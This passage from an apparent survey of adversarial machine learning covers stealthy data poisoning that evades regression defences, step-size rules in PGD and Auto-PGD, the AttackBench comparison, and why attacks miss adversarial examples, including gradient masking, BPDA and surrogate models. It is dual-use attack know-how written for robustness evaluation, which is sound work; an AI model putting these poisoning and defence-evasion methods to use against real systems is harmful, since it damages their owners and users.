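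Marchant and colleagues also avoided retraining during the attack by training the model once on clean data and treating it as fixed while the attack points moved. On the 3s and 8s, this reduced the attack time from 29.0 to 8.7 seconds, and the average number of requests before retraining changed only from 7.98 to 8.15. This works because the size of the correction depends directly on the removed point. It would not work in an attack on the accuracy of a linear model, because the validation loss depends on the attack point only through the trained parameters, so fixing them would make the hypergradient zero.

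### Regression attacks that evade defences

The most damaging poisoned points often look unusual, and some defences use this to find them. Jagielski and colleagues proposed TRIM, which repeatedly fits a regression model to the points with the smallest errors and leaves out the rest. It requires a rough estimate of how many points are poisoned. In most of their experiments, TRIM kept the error within 1 percent of the error without poisoning.

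Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, add the risk of detection to the attacker's objective:

A = αL − (1 − α)R, with α between 0 and 1

L is the validation loss and R is the detection risk, each divided by a reference value so that neither dominates. With α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and a smaller α makes the points harder to detect. For a single attack point, R is proportional to (r² − σ²)², where r is the distance between the point's response value and the clean model's prediction, and σ is the typical size of that distance for clean data. R is zero for a point exactly σ above or below the prediction, although Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe it as penalising points near those bounds. If the clean errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of the clean points lie more than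 σ from the prediction. That helps explain why TRIM can keep the poisoned points and discard clean ones.

The attack estimates hypergradients from truncated training runs and changes both features and responses, clipping them to their permitted ranges. It optimises the points in batches and doesn't revise finished batches, so it is partly greedy. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested TRIM and two other defences, using linear regression on all four datasets and neural networks on two. At α = 0.1, most of the defences gave a higher error than no defence. The stealthiest attacks also did the least damage to an undefended model, so a defence that raises the error may be adding to a fairly small initial harm.

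BayesClean, a defence proposed in the same paper, rejects points that are too far from a Bayesian regression model's predictions, given the model's uncertainty. It doesn't require an estimate of the number of poisoned points, and it did better than most alternatives when more than 20 to 30 percent of the points were poisoned. But the attack wasn't designed to evade BayesClean, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better.

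### What happens with larger networks?

With 100 training emails and about 15 percent poisoning, the 2017 attack raised the spam-detection error of a small neural network with ten hidden units to about 25 percent, and that of two linear models to about 30 percent. It worked much less well against a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. That network's Hessian has about 200 billion entries and would need about 800 gigabytes at four bytes each, so the attack had to rely on truncated training.

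Muñoz-González and colleagues trained this network on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, added ten attack points and repeated the experiment on five random splits of the data. The network's error rose only slightly, and not significantly. On the same task, ten optimised points raised a linear model's error from 2 to 4.3 percent, while random label flips raised it to 2.1 percent.

Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that deep networks may be more resilient to a very small fraction of poisoned data. A weak search could also explain the result, since the truncated hypergradient may have pointed in a poor direction. The poisoned images looked the same as the originals, which the researchers compare to the tiny changes in adversarial examples. But adversarial examples change the model's answer, and the poisoned images had almost no effect, so the attack may not have moved them far enough.

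The 2026 study attacked feed-forward networks that predicted loan interest rates and heart disease. The defences it tested generally did worse on these networks than on linear regression with the loan data. The networks predicted a single number from a table of features, so the results are weak evidence about large image classifiers. Demontis and colleagues point out that raising a model's overall error is much harder than changing a few chosen predictions. A large network that resists attacks on its overall error could still be vulnerable to attacks on chosen predictions.

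## Do line searches, fixed steps or decaying steps find stronger attacks?

For the same amount of computation, attacks on image classifiers usually work slightly better with steps that shrink during the run than with steps of a fixed size. On networks trained to resist attacks, the difference is often only a few tenths of a percentage point of accuracy. A line search is harder to compare with either, because it takes far fewer steps and uses most of its computation to choose their sizes.

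### Counting passes instead of iterations

Most of an attack's computation goes into running the model. A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass computes the gradient. An attack with fixed or scheduled steps needs one of each per iteration, while a line search adds a forward pass for every trial. The table shows how many iterations fit into 2,000 passes, using the first search of the radius-5 example for the line-search figures:

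| Method | Passes per iteration | Iterations in 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step or schedule | 2 | 1,000 |
| SecML's doubling-only search | 13 | 153 |
| SecML's bisection, grid of 0.1 | 21 | 95 |
| SecML's bisection, solver defaults | 45 | 44 |

A comparison at equal iterations would give the line search up to 22 times as much computation. A common budget of 100 fixed steps uses 200 passes, which is enough for only nine bisection searches on the 0.1 grid.

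Fewer moves can still be worthwhile if each one is much better. In the radius-5 example, two line searches take 34 passes and raise A from −11 to −0.099. The same 34 passes pay for 17 iterations of plain gradient ascent with a fixed multiplier:

| Fixed multiplier | A after 17 iterations |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −5.03 |
| 0.05 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | −2.00 |

A well-chosen fixed step easily beats the line search, but a badly chosen one does much worse. With a multiplier of 0.5, the second feature keeps jumping from one side of its peak to the other. The best multiplier depends on how sharply the objective curves, which varies between models and images and isn't known in advance. Trying several values takes passes, which a fair comparison has to count. A line search adapts to the slope at each point without this tuning.

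Fixed steps have a practical advantage when a graphics processor runs attacks on many images at once, because every image needs the same operations at the same time. In a line search, one image may need five trials and another fifteen, so the processor has to wait for the slowest image or regroup the batch.

A decaying schedule uses as many passes through the model as a fixed step size. Its long early steps search widely, and its shorter later steps let the attack settle on a peak in the loss. Most schedules follow a set formula regardless of the attack's progress. Auto-PGD, the best-known exception, shortens its steps only when progress is poor.

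### How Auto-PGD chooses its steps

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces Auto-PGD to fix three weaknesses of ordinary PGD. A fixed step may not converge even on a dome-shaped objective. The loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so extra iterations help little. PGD also makes no adjustment when progress stalls.

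The user chooses only the number of iterations, N. The attack then works as follows:

1. Set the step size η to 2ε and take one ordinary projected step from the starting point.
2. In each later iteration, compute the point z that an ordinary projected step from the current point x would reach. Then move to Π(x + 0.75(z − x) + 0.25(x − x_prev)), where x_prev is the point before x.
3. If the new point has the highest A so far, store it.
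4. At certain checkpoints, halve η if fewer than 75 percent of the updates since the last checkpoint raised A. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left η unchanged and the best A has not improved since then.
5. After halving η, go back to the best stored point and continue from there.
6. After N iterations, return the best stored point.

The ordinary step follows the steepest direction for the attack's norm, and a first step of 2ε can cross the whole ball. The momentum term 0.25(x − x_prev) repeats a quarter of the previous move, which keeps the direction from changing too abruptly while the steps are long.

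The first checkpoint comes after 22 percent of the iterations. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the last, down to a minimum of 6. For N = 100, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the attack halved η at every checkpoint, the step would shrink from 2ε to ε/64 by iteration 93. A larger N lengthens every interval, so the attack explores for longer before it settles.

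The two halving conditions detect different problems. Suppose the attack falls into a cycle of four points, with three small rises followed by one large fall. Exactly 75 percent of its updates raise A, so the first condition doesn't apply, but the best value never improves, so the second condition halves the step. The second condition can't apply at the checkpoint right after a halving, which gives the new step size time to work.

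Auto-PGD also avoids the endless alternation in the earlier ℓ∞ example, where sign steps of 0.4 moved back and forth between two points with A = −2.33. With N = 25, it begins with a step of 3. The first feature goes straight to its limit of 1.5, which is its best allowed value. The second feature, whose best value is 1, moves to 1.5, −0.38, 0.56, 1.5, −0.52 and 0.49. Only three of these six updates raise A, so at the first checkpoint the attack halves the step to 1.5 and returns to the best point found, where the second feature is 0.56. Three updates later, the second feature is 0.97 and A is −2.251, close to the best allowed value of −2.25.

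Auto-PGD takes one forward and one backward pass per iteration, like ordinary PGD, because its checks use values of A that the attack has already computed along with its gradients.

### Auto-PGD against fixed steps

Croce and Hein first compared Auto-PGD with a fixed-step attack on four networks, two from Mądry and colleagues and two trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training. They attacked 1,000 test images per network. They ran the fixed-step attack for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, using the same momentum as Auto-PGD. They ran Auto-PGD with six budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. At every budget, Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than any of the fixed steps had reached within the same number of iterations, and it almost always left fewer images correctly classified. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly but ended higher.

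A second comparison covered 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Each attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. The fixed-step attack came in six versions, with and without momentum and with steps of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε. The table shows the accuracy of five of the networks, named after their creators, when the attacks maximised the cross-entropy loss:

| Network | Fixed ε/10 | Fixed ε/4 | Fixed 2ε | ε/4 with momentum | Auto-PGD |
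|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.81% | 44.56% |
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% | 61.79% | 61.47% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 44.50% | 43.30% |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 71.48% | 69.36% |
| Wong and colleagues, MNIST | 87.16% | 87.40% | 90.19% | 86.30% | 84.74% |

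On the first two networks, the step size barely matters unless it is extreme, and Auto-PGD gains less than half a point over a fixed step of ε/4. It gains 2.7 points on the MNIST network, and momentum alone accounts for 1.1 of them.

The network from Zhang and Xu shows the opposite pattern. Steps of 2ε, the worst choice elsewhere, do best by almost 7 points. Croce and Hein suspect that defences like this one distort the loss so much that the gradient is a poor guide, and that PGD with huge steps then works as a random search with some help from the gradient. Tuning the step size would not have revealed that all five figures in that row are far too high. The AutoAttack package reduced the network's accuracy to 36.45 percent.

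Auto-PGD beat the best of the six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 networks with the cross-entropy loss, and on 37 and 35 with two other losses. This comparison favors the fixed steps, because it picks the best version separately for each network and so allows them six times as many passes. The fixed version that did best most often used momentum and a step of ε/4. Compared with that version, Auto-PGD lowered average accuracy from 54.84 to 54.00 percent with cross-entropy, and from 50.42 to 49.46 percent and 50.47 to 48.53 percent with the other losses. Switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses while keeping the fixed step lowered accuracy by more than 4 points, so the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step.

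Croce and Hein did not test the halving rule and the return to the best point separately, so we can't tell which helps more. The networks they attacked also date from 2020 or earlier.

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) later found similar results on 15 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them newer. Both attacks used the cross-entropy loss and ran for 100 iterations without restarts. Auto-PGD did better on every network, but only by 0.05 to 0.52 points, with an average of 0.23. Part of this difference might come from the starting points, because Auto-PGD started from random points and the fixed-step attack started from the original images.

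### Schedules fixed in advance

A schedule that doesn't depend on the objective may gain almost as much. Antoniou and colleagues ran their attack, which switches between three losses during a run, with a fixed step of ε/4 and with two schedules from earlier attacks. One schedule cuts the step to a tenth at two points in the run. The other lowers it from 2ε to 0 along a cosine curve, fastest in the middle. All runs had 100 iterations and no restarts.

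Both schedules beat the fixed step on all 15 networks. On average, accuracy fell by a further 0.13 points with the stepped schedule and 0.15 points with the cosine one, which is 15 of the 10,000 test images. The differences ranged from 0.01 to 0.40 points. The attack used the same losses and the same number of passes each time, so this is good evidence that the schedules caused the difference. They require no extra computation, so there is little reason to keep the step fixed, although doing so will rarely change the measured accuracy much.

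The fixed-step version of this attack also did better than Auto-PGD on all 15 networks, whichever of two losses Auto-PGD used, because switching losses made up for the cruder steps.

Decaying steps are not always the best choice. In a minimum-distance attack, steps that grow can work better. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *PGD-Imp*, start from the original image and stop at the first success after the change has become large enough to survive rounding to whole grey levels. The lengths of their 100 planned steps add up to ε, here 8 grey levels, so the attack needs no projection onto the ball. They compared five schedules on a ResNet-50 network:

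| Step sizes | Average iterations | Average ℓ2 length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Rising in a straight line | 34.2 | 0.89 |
| Rising along a cosine curve | 42.0 | 0.90 |
| Constant | 31.9 | 0.96 |
| Falling along a cosine curve | 34.4 | 1.03 |
| Falling in a straight line | 34.4 | 1.03 |

All five schedules fooled the network on every image, but the falling ones needed the largest changes. By the 34th step, a linearly rising schedule has used about 12 percent of its total movement, while a linearly falling one has used about 56 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that smaller steps before the stop let the attack cross the decision boundary with less overshoot. This reason for starting with small steps doesn't apply to an attack meant to maximize loss within a fixed ε.

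### Random step sizes

Another way to avoid getting stuck is to vary the steps at random. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, give every pixel its own step size in every iteration, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2a. The average step is a, so they could compare the method with a fixed step of the same average length. They attacked two networks from Mądry and colleagues, with ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. The table shows the accuracy that remained:

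| Data and number of steps | Fixed steps | Random steps |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 steps | 47.04% | 45.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 steps | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| MNIST, 100 steps | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST, 500 steps | 91.91% | 91.00% |

Restarting the 20-step fixed attack ten times reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.21 percent. A single run of 100 random steps did equally well with at most half as many steps per image.

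In Chiang and colleagues' table, the advantage of random steps over fixed steps on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 1.12 points at 20 steps to 0.09 at 100, although they describe it as growing with the number of steps. They also found that tuning the step size improved the fixed-step attack on CIFAR-10, so part of the gap came from a poorly chosen step size. The evidence for random steps is stronger on MNIST, where they ran 40-step attacks with a range of average step sizes and every random version beat every fixed one.

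Random steps help because the attack no longer returns to exactly the same points. In the example with alternating sign steps, the second feature would land somewhere new each time and sometimes come close to its best value. But the steps never get shorter on average, so the attack keeps moving around a peak instead of converging to it. That does little harm here because the attack stops at its first success, but an attacker who wants a high loss would have to store the best point found.

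### Accepting only updates that help

A line search such as SecML's bisection rejects any step that makes the objective worse. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) tested this rule without the rest of the line search, in an unusual attack on an image classifier that keeps adjusting itself to the images it receives. The attacker adds altered images to a batch so that the adjusted classifier misclassifies other people's images if they carry a certain mark, such as a faint wave pattern. The attack takes 500 projected gradient steps with a fixed multiplier, using a local copy of the original model.

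In one experiment, they accepted an update only if it reduced the attack's loss after projection, and otherwise discarded it. They tried this with five methods of adjusting the classifier:

| Adjustment method | Success, all updates accepted | Success, only improvements accepted | Updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 89.59% | 89.28% | 3.20% |
| RPL | 93.17% | 92.86% | 3.19% |
| EATA | 90.21% | 90.00% | 3.28% |
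| SAR | 95.90% | 95.72% | 3.18% |
| DeYO | 91.15% | 90.77% | 3.41% |

The attack rejected about 16 of its 500 updates, and its success rate fell by 0.18 to 0.38 percentage points. Accepting an occasional bad update therefore did no harm in this attack and may have helped slightly.

The experiment leaves out the more useful half of a line search, which is looking for a better step after rejecting a bad one. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack draws a new batch in every iteration, so the update after a rejection is usually different. An ordinary attack on a single image with a fixed step would compute and reject the same update forever, because nothing changes after a rejection. The safeguard makes sense there only if the step also gets shorter or the direction changes.

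### Ranking attacks at equal cost

The largest comparison at an equal compute budget is AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the inventors' own code. The targets are five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, including an undefended one for each dataset. AttackBench wraps each network to count forward and backward passes, and stops the attack after 2,000 passes per image. It then takes the smallest successful change found at any point in the run, even if the attack's own code would have returned something else.

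To score an attack, AttackBench plots the network's accuracy against ε and measures the area under the curve. A stronger attack lowers accuracy at smaller values of ε and so leaves a smaller area. The benchmark also draws a curve for an ideal attack, using the smallest change that any of the tested attacks found for each image. With ρ for the accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ for the point where the ideal curve reaches zero, the score is

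(ρε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the ideal attack)

If ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 10, and the two areas are 4 and 3, the score is (9 − 4)/(9 − 3), or 83 percent. An attack that matches the ideal on every image scores 100 percent, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. The final ranking uses the average score over the networks. The ideal is only the best of the tested attacks, so an attack could score 100 percent even if a smaller successful change exists.

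These are the scores under the ℓ∞ norm of four attacks that reached the top five on both datasets:

| Attack | Step size | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, aimed at several wrong classes in turn | adaptive | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Auto-PGD | adaptive | 97.5% | 97% |
| BIM, another name for I-FGSM | fixed | 94.6% | 98% |
| PDPGD, a minimum-distance attack | scheduled | 90.8% | 98.2% |

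No attack ranked first under any norm uses a fixed step, which Cinà and colleagues take as confirmation that shrinking steps lead to better results. The attacks differ in many other ways, so the evidence is weaker than that. BIM, which uses a fixed step, also ranked above the ordinary version of Auto-PGD on ImageNet. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient or otherwise make the step length independent of the gradient's size, which may matter as much as the schedule.

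Attacks with a fixed limit, such as Auto-PGD and BIM, also have to split the 2,000 passes among runs at different values of ε. The ranking therefore favors attacks that make quick progress, and it might change if all 2,000 passes were used on a single ε.

Results often differed more between implementations than between step rules. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm, Auto-PGD scored 90.9 percent with the original code and about 26 percent with the ART library. ART used five random starting points by default instead of one, which used up the passes before the attack could try smaller values of ε. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, Auto-PGD scored 97 percent with the AdvLib library but 39.1 percent with the original code. The two versions maximise different losses by default.

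Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors in the code they tested. Among the failures they describe are these:

- The original code of an attack called BB crashes unless every image in the batch is already misclassified at the start.
- DeepFool in the Torchattacks library can fail on a batch because it looks up a class number that doesn't exist.
- The ℓ0 version of the FMN attack in Foolbox, which limits how many features change, crashes during projection.

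They also found that some versions of two other attacks run two backward passes per iteration when one is enough. These versions complete fewer iterations for the same number of passes, and a comparison at equal iterations would hide this extra computation.

AttackBench provides little evidence about line searches over step sizes. Cinà and colleagues use "line search" to mean the search for the smallest successful ε, and SecML is not among their six libraries. Croce and Hein, like Antoniou and colleagues, compared only fixed, scheduled and adaptive steps, so their results also don't show how bisection would compare with a good schedule on a deep network. The pass counts suggest that bisection would do poorly on a small budget. On the coarse grid, it could make only nine updates in the 200 passes that Auto-PGD uses for 100, so each would have to achieve as much as eleven of Auto-PGD's. Better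 steps can gain little on networks like the first two in the 2020 comparison, where every moderate step size gave almost the same accuracy.

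## Why can a finished attack miss an adversarial example?

An attack can end without fooling the model even though the feasible set contains an adversarial example. The search may have stopped at a poor local maximum, where every small allowed move lowers the objective but a distant point has a higher value. It may have stalled in a flat region, where the gradient is close to zero. The model's design or a coding error may also have made the gradient point in an unhelpful direction.

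Because an attack can miss adversarial examples, its results give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack then fools it on 30 of those 90. Robust accuracy is at most 60 percent, and it could be much lower, because a stronger search might succeed on some of the remaining 60 images.

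### Why a better line search isn't enough

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate a poor local maximum with a linear classifier that has one feature and three classes. To put numbers on their example, let u be the change to the feature, between −1 and 1, and let z₀ be the score of the true class. The scores of the two wrong classes, relative to z₀, are

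z₁ − z₀ = 0.6u − 0.8 and z₂ − z₀ = −1.1u − 0.8

The attacker maximises the larger of the two, and the model errs when this value is positive. The value is −0.8 at u = 0 and rises in both directions, to −0.2 at u = 1 and 0.3 at u = −1. Only changes below about −0.73 fool the model. At u = 0.2 the gradient is 0.6, so an attack that starts there moves right and ends at u = 1, where the model is still correct. A perfect line search would reach the same point sooner, because it would only search to the right.

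In a flat region, the gradient g may be exactly zero. Then x + ηg equals x for every step size η, so the projection arc is a single point and the line search cannot move x. If g is tiny but nonzero, dividing it by its length restores the step length, and a long trial step may cross a short plateau, but the step's direction may be mostly rounding error.

A misleading gradient still produces an ordinary projection arc, but the arc runs through the wrong part of the feasible set. The line search returns the best point it finds on that arc, or the current point if none is better, so the attack can finish without finding an adversarial example elsewhere in the set.

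### How the PDF attack escaped flat regions

In the 2013 study of PDF detectors, the attack on neural networks stopped after a few iterations for most malicious files. Biggio and colleagues give the gradient of such a network's output g, for keyword count i, as

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖδₖ(1 − δₖ)vₖᵢ

Here δₖ is the output of hidden unit k, vₖᵢ is the weight from keyword i to that unit, and wₖ is the unit's weight in the final sum. The gradient can be tiny because the detector is confident, which makes g(1 − g) tiny, or because the hidden units' outputs are close to 0 or 1, which makes each δₖ(1 − δₖ) tiny.

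Biggio and colleagues restored progress by rewarding resemblance to known harmless files. With n harmless files xᵢ, the attack minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖₁/h)

Each exponential compares the attack file x with one harmless file. It is 1 if their keyword counts are the same and shrinks as they differ more. The sum estimates the density of harmless files around x. The bandwidth h controls how far a harmless file can be from x and still add much to the sum, and λ controls the weight of the whole term.

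The study used at most the 50 nearest harmless files, with h = 10 and λ = 500. With all 50, λ/(nh) equals 1, so a harmless file 10 keywords away contributes e⁻¹, or about 0.37, to the size of the derivative for each keyword count that differs. A file 50 keywords away still contributes 0.007, far more than the derivative of g usually contributes when g(1 − g) is one millionth. One file at distance 10 also adds 3.7 to F, while g can change by at most 1. The density term therefore dominates the objective, and far from the decision boundary the attack mostly makes the file more like harmless ones.

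Adding the density term makes the attack's route less direct. The attack became less successful against linear detectors, where the plain gradient already pointed the right way, because it had to add more keywords to evade them. The term helped against support vector machines with curved boundaries and helped most against neural networks. The attacker also needs a collection of harmless files, and can't always imitate them, because the attack can add keywords but not remove them.

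Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, deliberately created flat regions. Their support vector machines compare an input with training points using exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between them. On a dataset with two features, models with γ = 100 and γ = 10,000 both classified every test point correctly. Gradient descent from two chosen points reached the first model's decision boundary, but with the second model it moved away from the boundary or needed many more steps. At d = 0.3, exp(−γd²) is about 0.0001 for the first model, but for the second it is e⁻⁹⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero.

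Han and Rubinstein propose such narrow comparisons as a defence against gradient descent. This evidence doesn't cover an attacker who starts near a point of the other class, where the score isn't flat.

Han and Rubinstein also change the objective for models with several classes. They minimise the ratio of the current class's score to its rival's, instead of the difference between them. Suppose a step lowers the current class's score from 0.010 to 0.005 and the rival's from 0.004 to 0.002. The difference halves, but the ranking is no closer to changing. The ratio stays at 2.5, so the step doesn't improve their objective. They found this objective more effective than ordinary gradient descent.

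### When do restarts help?

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the runs ended at similar loss values. This suggests that a typical run is about as good as most others, but there could still be a better maximum that few starting points lead to.

If one run finds an adversarial example with probability p, then R independent runs find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴿ. For p = 0.001, ten runs succeed 1 percent of the time, so a tester would almost always see ten similar failures. With 1,800 runs, the probability of success rises to 83 percent.

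Gowal and colleagues tested this with very large budgets. They gave each ordinary run 1,000 steps, and used 1,800 restarts on an MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues and 180 on two CIFAR-10 networks. They compared this with an attack that used the same number of gradients but aimed each run at one particular wrong class. The table shows the accuracy that remained:

| Network | Ordinary PGD | Runs aimed at each wrong class | Best result per image from all attacks |
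|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

On MNIST, a tuned attack with 50 restarts of 100 steps had found no adversarial example for 89.03 percent of images, and the larger budget found them for another 0.8 percent. Each run was also ten times longer, so the gain can't be attributed to restarts alone. Gowal and colleagues attribute the importance of restarts on this network to its scores, which change less linearly around each image and so create more local maxima.

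On CIFAR-10, further restarts of ordinary PGD barely helped. Restarts did help Chiang and colleagues, whose runs had only 20 steps, so restarts can make up for short runs even when they do little for long ones.

The attack can also start from a point in another class. Demontis and colleagues add a second run of this kind for nonlinear classifiers and cite earlier attacks that benefited from it. In the three-class example, a class 2 point at u = −3 projects to u = −1, which already fools the model, but a class 1 point at u = 2 projects to u = 1 and leaves the attack at the poor maximum. With more than two classes, a single starting point may come from the wrong class.

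### Losses on scores, and a run for each class

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on probabilities, which the network computes from its scores (logits). With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the wrong class's score equals the probability of that class. If the true class's score is 20 higher, this probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If it is 110 higher, the probability is too small for single-precision arithmetic, so the computer stores zero and the attack has no gradient.

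The margin loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the true score, avoids this. Its slope is 1 with respect to the highest wrong score and −1 with respect to the true score, however confident the model is.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), two of the networks for classifying voting ballots often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, which made the attack's gradients zero. The DLR loss, which Croce and Hein designed for Auto-PGD, divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so it can't be used with two classes. A modified version that works with two classes overcame the zero gradients.

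How much the loss matters depends on the network. Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin loss did equally well on most models, but changing the loss had a larger effect in tests by Croce and Hein and by Pintor and colleagues. Using scores doesn't remove every flat region. In the PDF detectors, it would have removed the factor g(1 − g) but left the factors δₖ(1 − δₖ) from the hidden units.

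The margin loss has its own weakness, because it follows whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. In the three-class example, this draws the attack towards class 1, whose score can't exceed the correct class's within the limit. A run aimed only at class 2 maximises −1.1u − 0.8, which has the same slope everywhere, so it reaches u = −1 from any starting point.

Gowal and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the scores are linear functions of the input and the feasible set is convex, one run for each wrong class always finds the best attack. Each run maximises a single linear function, which has no local maxima below the global maximum on a convex set, whereas the largest of several linear functions can have many.

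In a simulation of a million random linear classifiers with three classes, two ordinary runs found an adversarial example in 96.16 percent of the cases where one existed. That rate fell to 92.39 percent when only one wrong class was reachable. Two runs, one aimed at each wrong class, found an adversarial example whenever one existed.

The guarantee doesn't apply to neural networks because they aren't linear, but networks trained to resist attacks often behave almost linearly near an image. On four such CIFAR-10 networks, running the attack once for each wrong class did better than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts.

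The choice can also change which network looks better. Under ordinary PGD, an ImageNet network with added denoising layers appeared more robust than the same network without them. When Gowal and colleagues aimed separate runs at different classes, the two were about equally robust.

### Gradients that point the wrong way

Some defences process each image before classifying it, and the processing may have no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Most tiny changes have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but a change of 0.1 still reaches the classifier. An attacker can keep the rounding when computing the model's output but treat the rounding's derivative as 1 when computing the gradient. Researchers call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attack is weaker if it leaves the rounding out of both calculations,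 because it then optimises against a different model.

Other models add randomness, so the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EoT), averages the loss over many random draws, which reduces the noise but multiplies the computation.

*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, seemed robust under standard attacks, but its accuracy collapsed when the attacks accounted for its compression step. Defences whose reconstructions looked highly realistic lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. Attacks using the true gradient were usually the strongest or close to it. But at the large limit of ε = 16/255, BPDA with a substitute network sometimes did better, so an attack can miss adversarial examples even when its gradient is computed correctly.

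Errors in code can also make an attack miss an adversarial example. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes work by Kassis and colleagues on defences that clean each image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. The software computed the wrong gradients through the cleaning steps, so tests of these defences had followed the wrong directions.

Pintor and colleagues identified a different problem in AutoAttack, which returns the unaltered image if it finds no adversarial example. This is harmless when testing the attacked model itself, but a tester who wants to transfer the result to another model loses an altered image that might have fooled that model.

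### Why smoother surrogates can work better

An attacker can also avoid a poor gradient by running the attack on a surrogate model. To find which surrogates work best, Demontis and colleagues trained six kinds of model on their MNIST images, each in a simpler and a more complex version. For example, the simpler neural network was trained with a penalty on large weights, unlike the more complex one. They attacked 1,000 test images, mostly using the models that have gradients, and repeated everything with ten random splits of the data.

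For each of the five kinds of model with gradients, the simpler version was the better surrogate on average, with a p-value below 0.01. With ten repetitions, this test gives a p-value that low only if the simpler version is better in all ten. On Android malware, three of the five kinds had p-values below 0.01. The other two, logistic regression and neural networks, had p-values of 0.02, which means the simpler version was better in nine of the ten repetitions. These tests show that the advantage was consistent but don't establish that it was large.

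Demontis and colleagues explain the result by how much the loss at a given point changes when they train the surrogate on different data. A complex model's loss changes more and has more local maxima close to the original image. The attack tends to stop at one of these maxima after changing the image only slightly, and the target model's loss may not have a maximum there.

Attacks using surrogates also worked on random forests, which have no gradient to follow. One tree's output depended on whether a single pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Attacks under an ℓ2 limit change almost every pixel, so they cross many such thresholds. Forests were much more robust on the Android data, where the attacker could change only a few features.

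Some poisoning points made on a surrogate did more damage than points optimised directly on the target. The direct attack had complete knowledge of the target, so its search must have ended at a poor maximum. The best surrogates for poisoning were generally about as complex as the target. This is less certain on a small dataset of faces, where Demontis and colleagues found no significant difference between simpler and more complex surrogates.

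### Checking why an attack failed

Pintor and colleagues turned the common failures into six automatic checks:

| Warning sign | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the code can't compute it | Use BPDA for the faulty component |
| The loss changes by 10 percent or more, on average, at 100 random points within 0.001 of the input | Average over random draws |
| An earlier point fooled the model but the returned point doesn't | Return the best point found |
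| The last ten iterations produced at least 1 percent of the total improvement | Take more steps or longer ones |
| The point fools the surrogate but not the target | Include every part of the defence in the objective |
| The attack fails even without a distance limit | Change the loss |

The tester runs the first two checks on a small random sample before the full attack, because a full run is pointless if the gradient is useless. The tester runs the next three after the attack. If they reveal no problem and the attack still fails, the tester removes the distance limit. Adversarial examples must then exist, because the attacker could turn the image into one of another class, so any failure must be due to the search.

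An attack can pass all six checks and still miss an adversarial example. In the three-class example, the run that ends at u = 1 has a steady gradient, converges and returns its best point. Without the distance limit, it would continue to the right and fool the model once u exceeds 1.33. The run passes every check but misses the adversarial example at u = −1, which is within the original limit. Pintor and colleagues also caution that passing the checks doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

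Testers can also check for missed adversarial examples by varying ε. A larger feasible set contains every point of the smaller one, so true robust accuracy can't rise as ε grows. If measured accuracy rises at a larger ε, the search has missed adversarial examples that it found at a smaller one, and the tester can reuse them. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found that Auto-PGD's results on one ballot classifier did not change monotonically with ε.

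### Overestimated defences in 2025 and 2026

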